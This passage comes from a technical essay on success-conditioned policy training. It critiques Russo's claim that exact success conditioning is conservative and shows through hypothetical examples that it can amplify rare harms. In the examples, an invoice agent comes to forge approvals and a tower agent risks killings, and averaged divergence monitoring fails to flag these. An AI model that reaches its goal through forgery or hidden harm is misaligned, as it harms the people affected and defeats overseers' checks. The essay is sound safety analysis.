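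We can also tell from the event itself whether the conditioned policy will behave as expected. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies agents that learn to imitate the runs that reached a given goal. It proves that, with unlimited data, such an agent reaches the goal reliably if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the world's probabilities unchanged. In that case the agent's actual runs have the same distribution as the conditioned ones, so the 1/p cap also holds.

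Their gambling example shows the loss of reliability. One action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The agent imitates only runs that earned 1, which leaves out the losing gambles. As a result, it gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

To avoid this, Paster and colleagues train a network to group runs by what the agent did rather than how lucky it was, and condition on each group's average reward. On scales where the best possible average is 1, the method raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling task and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. The experiments measured average reward, so they don't show whether the method also limits rare harms.

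### What success conditioning guarantees

Many training methods imitate successful runs, and Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what the exact version of this optimizes. His central result concerns the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the probability ratio under the base policy. The ratio for an action is V(s,a)/V(s), so its variance is

variance of V(s,a) / V(s)².

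Russo calls this quantity the action-influence, since it measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. It also equals the relative improvement in that chance when the agent chooses one action from the conditioned policy and then returns to the base policy. The chance of success is then the average of V(s,a)², divided by V(s). Subtracting V(s) and then dividing by V(s) gives the same variance over V(s)². So the policy's movement, its relative one-step improvement and the action-influence are equal in every situation.

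Success conditioning barely changes the policy when the choice of action has little effect on success. In Russo's example, an agent chooses each of two options half the time, and the options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Success conditioning raises the agent's success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, although always choosing the better option would give 50.5%. The chi-squared divergence between the new and old policies and the relative improvement in success rate are both 0.0001.

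Russo therefore describes success conditioning as conservative. His abstract states that the exact version "cannot degrade performance or induce dangerous distribution shift". The theory assumes that success is a yes-or-no outcome, that success is possible from every unfinished situation, and that the policy can use the full relevant history. Except in one theorem, it also assumes that training reproduces the conditioned policy exactly. Under these assumptions, he proves that conditioning does not lower the policy's probability of success in any situation.

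"Dangerous" here refers to performance. When a policy changes, it reaches different situations, where actions that looked good before may work badly. Russo shows that exact success conditioning avoids this problem, but the theorem doesn't cover harm an agent does while still succeeding.

Both examples satisfy the theorem, but in both the claim is false in the sense that matters for safety. The invoice agent's success rate rises from 90.01% to 100%, while forgery becomes a thousand times as common. In the second tower variant with 65 bricks, the probability of success rises from about 2 × 10^-39 to 1, and the risk of a killing rises from less than one in 10^18 to 60%. A failed tower has to count as finished here, since success is no longer possible.

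The policy changes are also far from conservative. On days without approval, the chi-squared divergence is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, which is enough to raise the probability of forgery from 0.1% to 100%. Russo proves that a fixed chi-squared limit would restrain rare actions far more than a KL limit does, but success conditioning has no fixed limit, because the action-influence sets it in each situation.

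Russo suggests monitoring how far the policy moves during training as a sign of how much it will improve. His measure sums the divergence over the steps of each successful base run, then averages over those runs. In the invoice example it is only 0.11, because days without approval are rare in those runs. This correctly predicts the 11% relative improvement in success. The divergence is about 100 when weighted by how often the deployed agent meets such days. A developer who wants to detect new harmful behavior should use the second weighting and look at the largest changes as well as the average.

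A model trained on a finite dataset may learn little about what to do on days without approval, because only about one successful run in 9,000 contains a forgery. Russo's theorem on imperfect training limits the resulting error in the success rate to √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the excess training loss. In his proof, M is the largest factor by which any situation is more common under the new policy than it was among successful runs. Here M is 900, the same factor by which bad luck exceeded the cap. Even with an excess loss of 0.001 nats per run, the theorem allows an error of up to 67 percentage points.

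Russo discusses how conditioning on a substitute for the real objective can reduce performance. He simulates a choice among 100 options, of which 99 have volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one has steady rewards averaging 0.9. Conditioning on a moderately high reward favors the steady option and works better than using the true objective. Conditioning on a very high reward favors volatile options that occasionally reach it by chance, and average reward falls. An unmeasured harm is a similar mismatch between the conditioning event and what the designers want, but the success rate does not reveal it.

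The small steps in Russo's two-option example add up if developers repeat them. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated exact success conditioning converges, for a broad class of decision problems, to the best performance achievable using only actions the base policy sometimes takes. They regard the method's slowness as a source of stability, but 230 rounds are enough to make Russo's agent choose the better option 99% of the time. If that option were a harmful action with a base probability of 10^-20, its probability would pass one half after about 2,300 rounds, although each round would raise it by at most about 2% of its current value.
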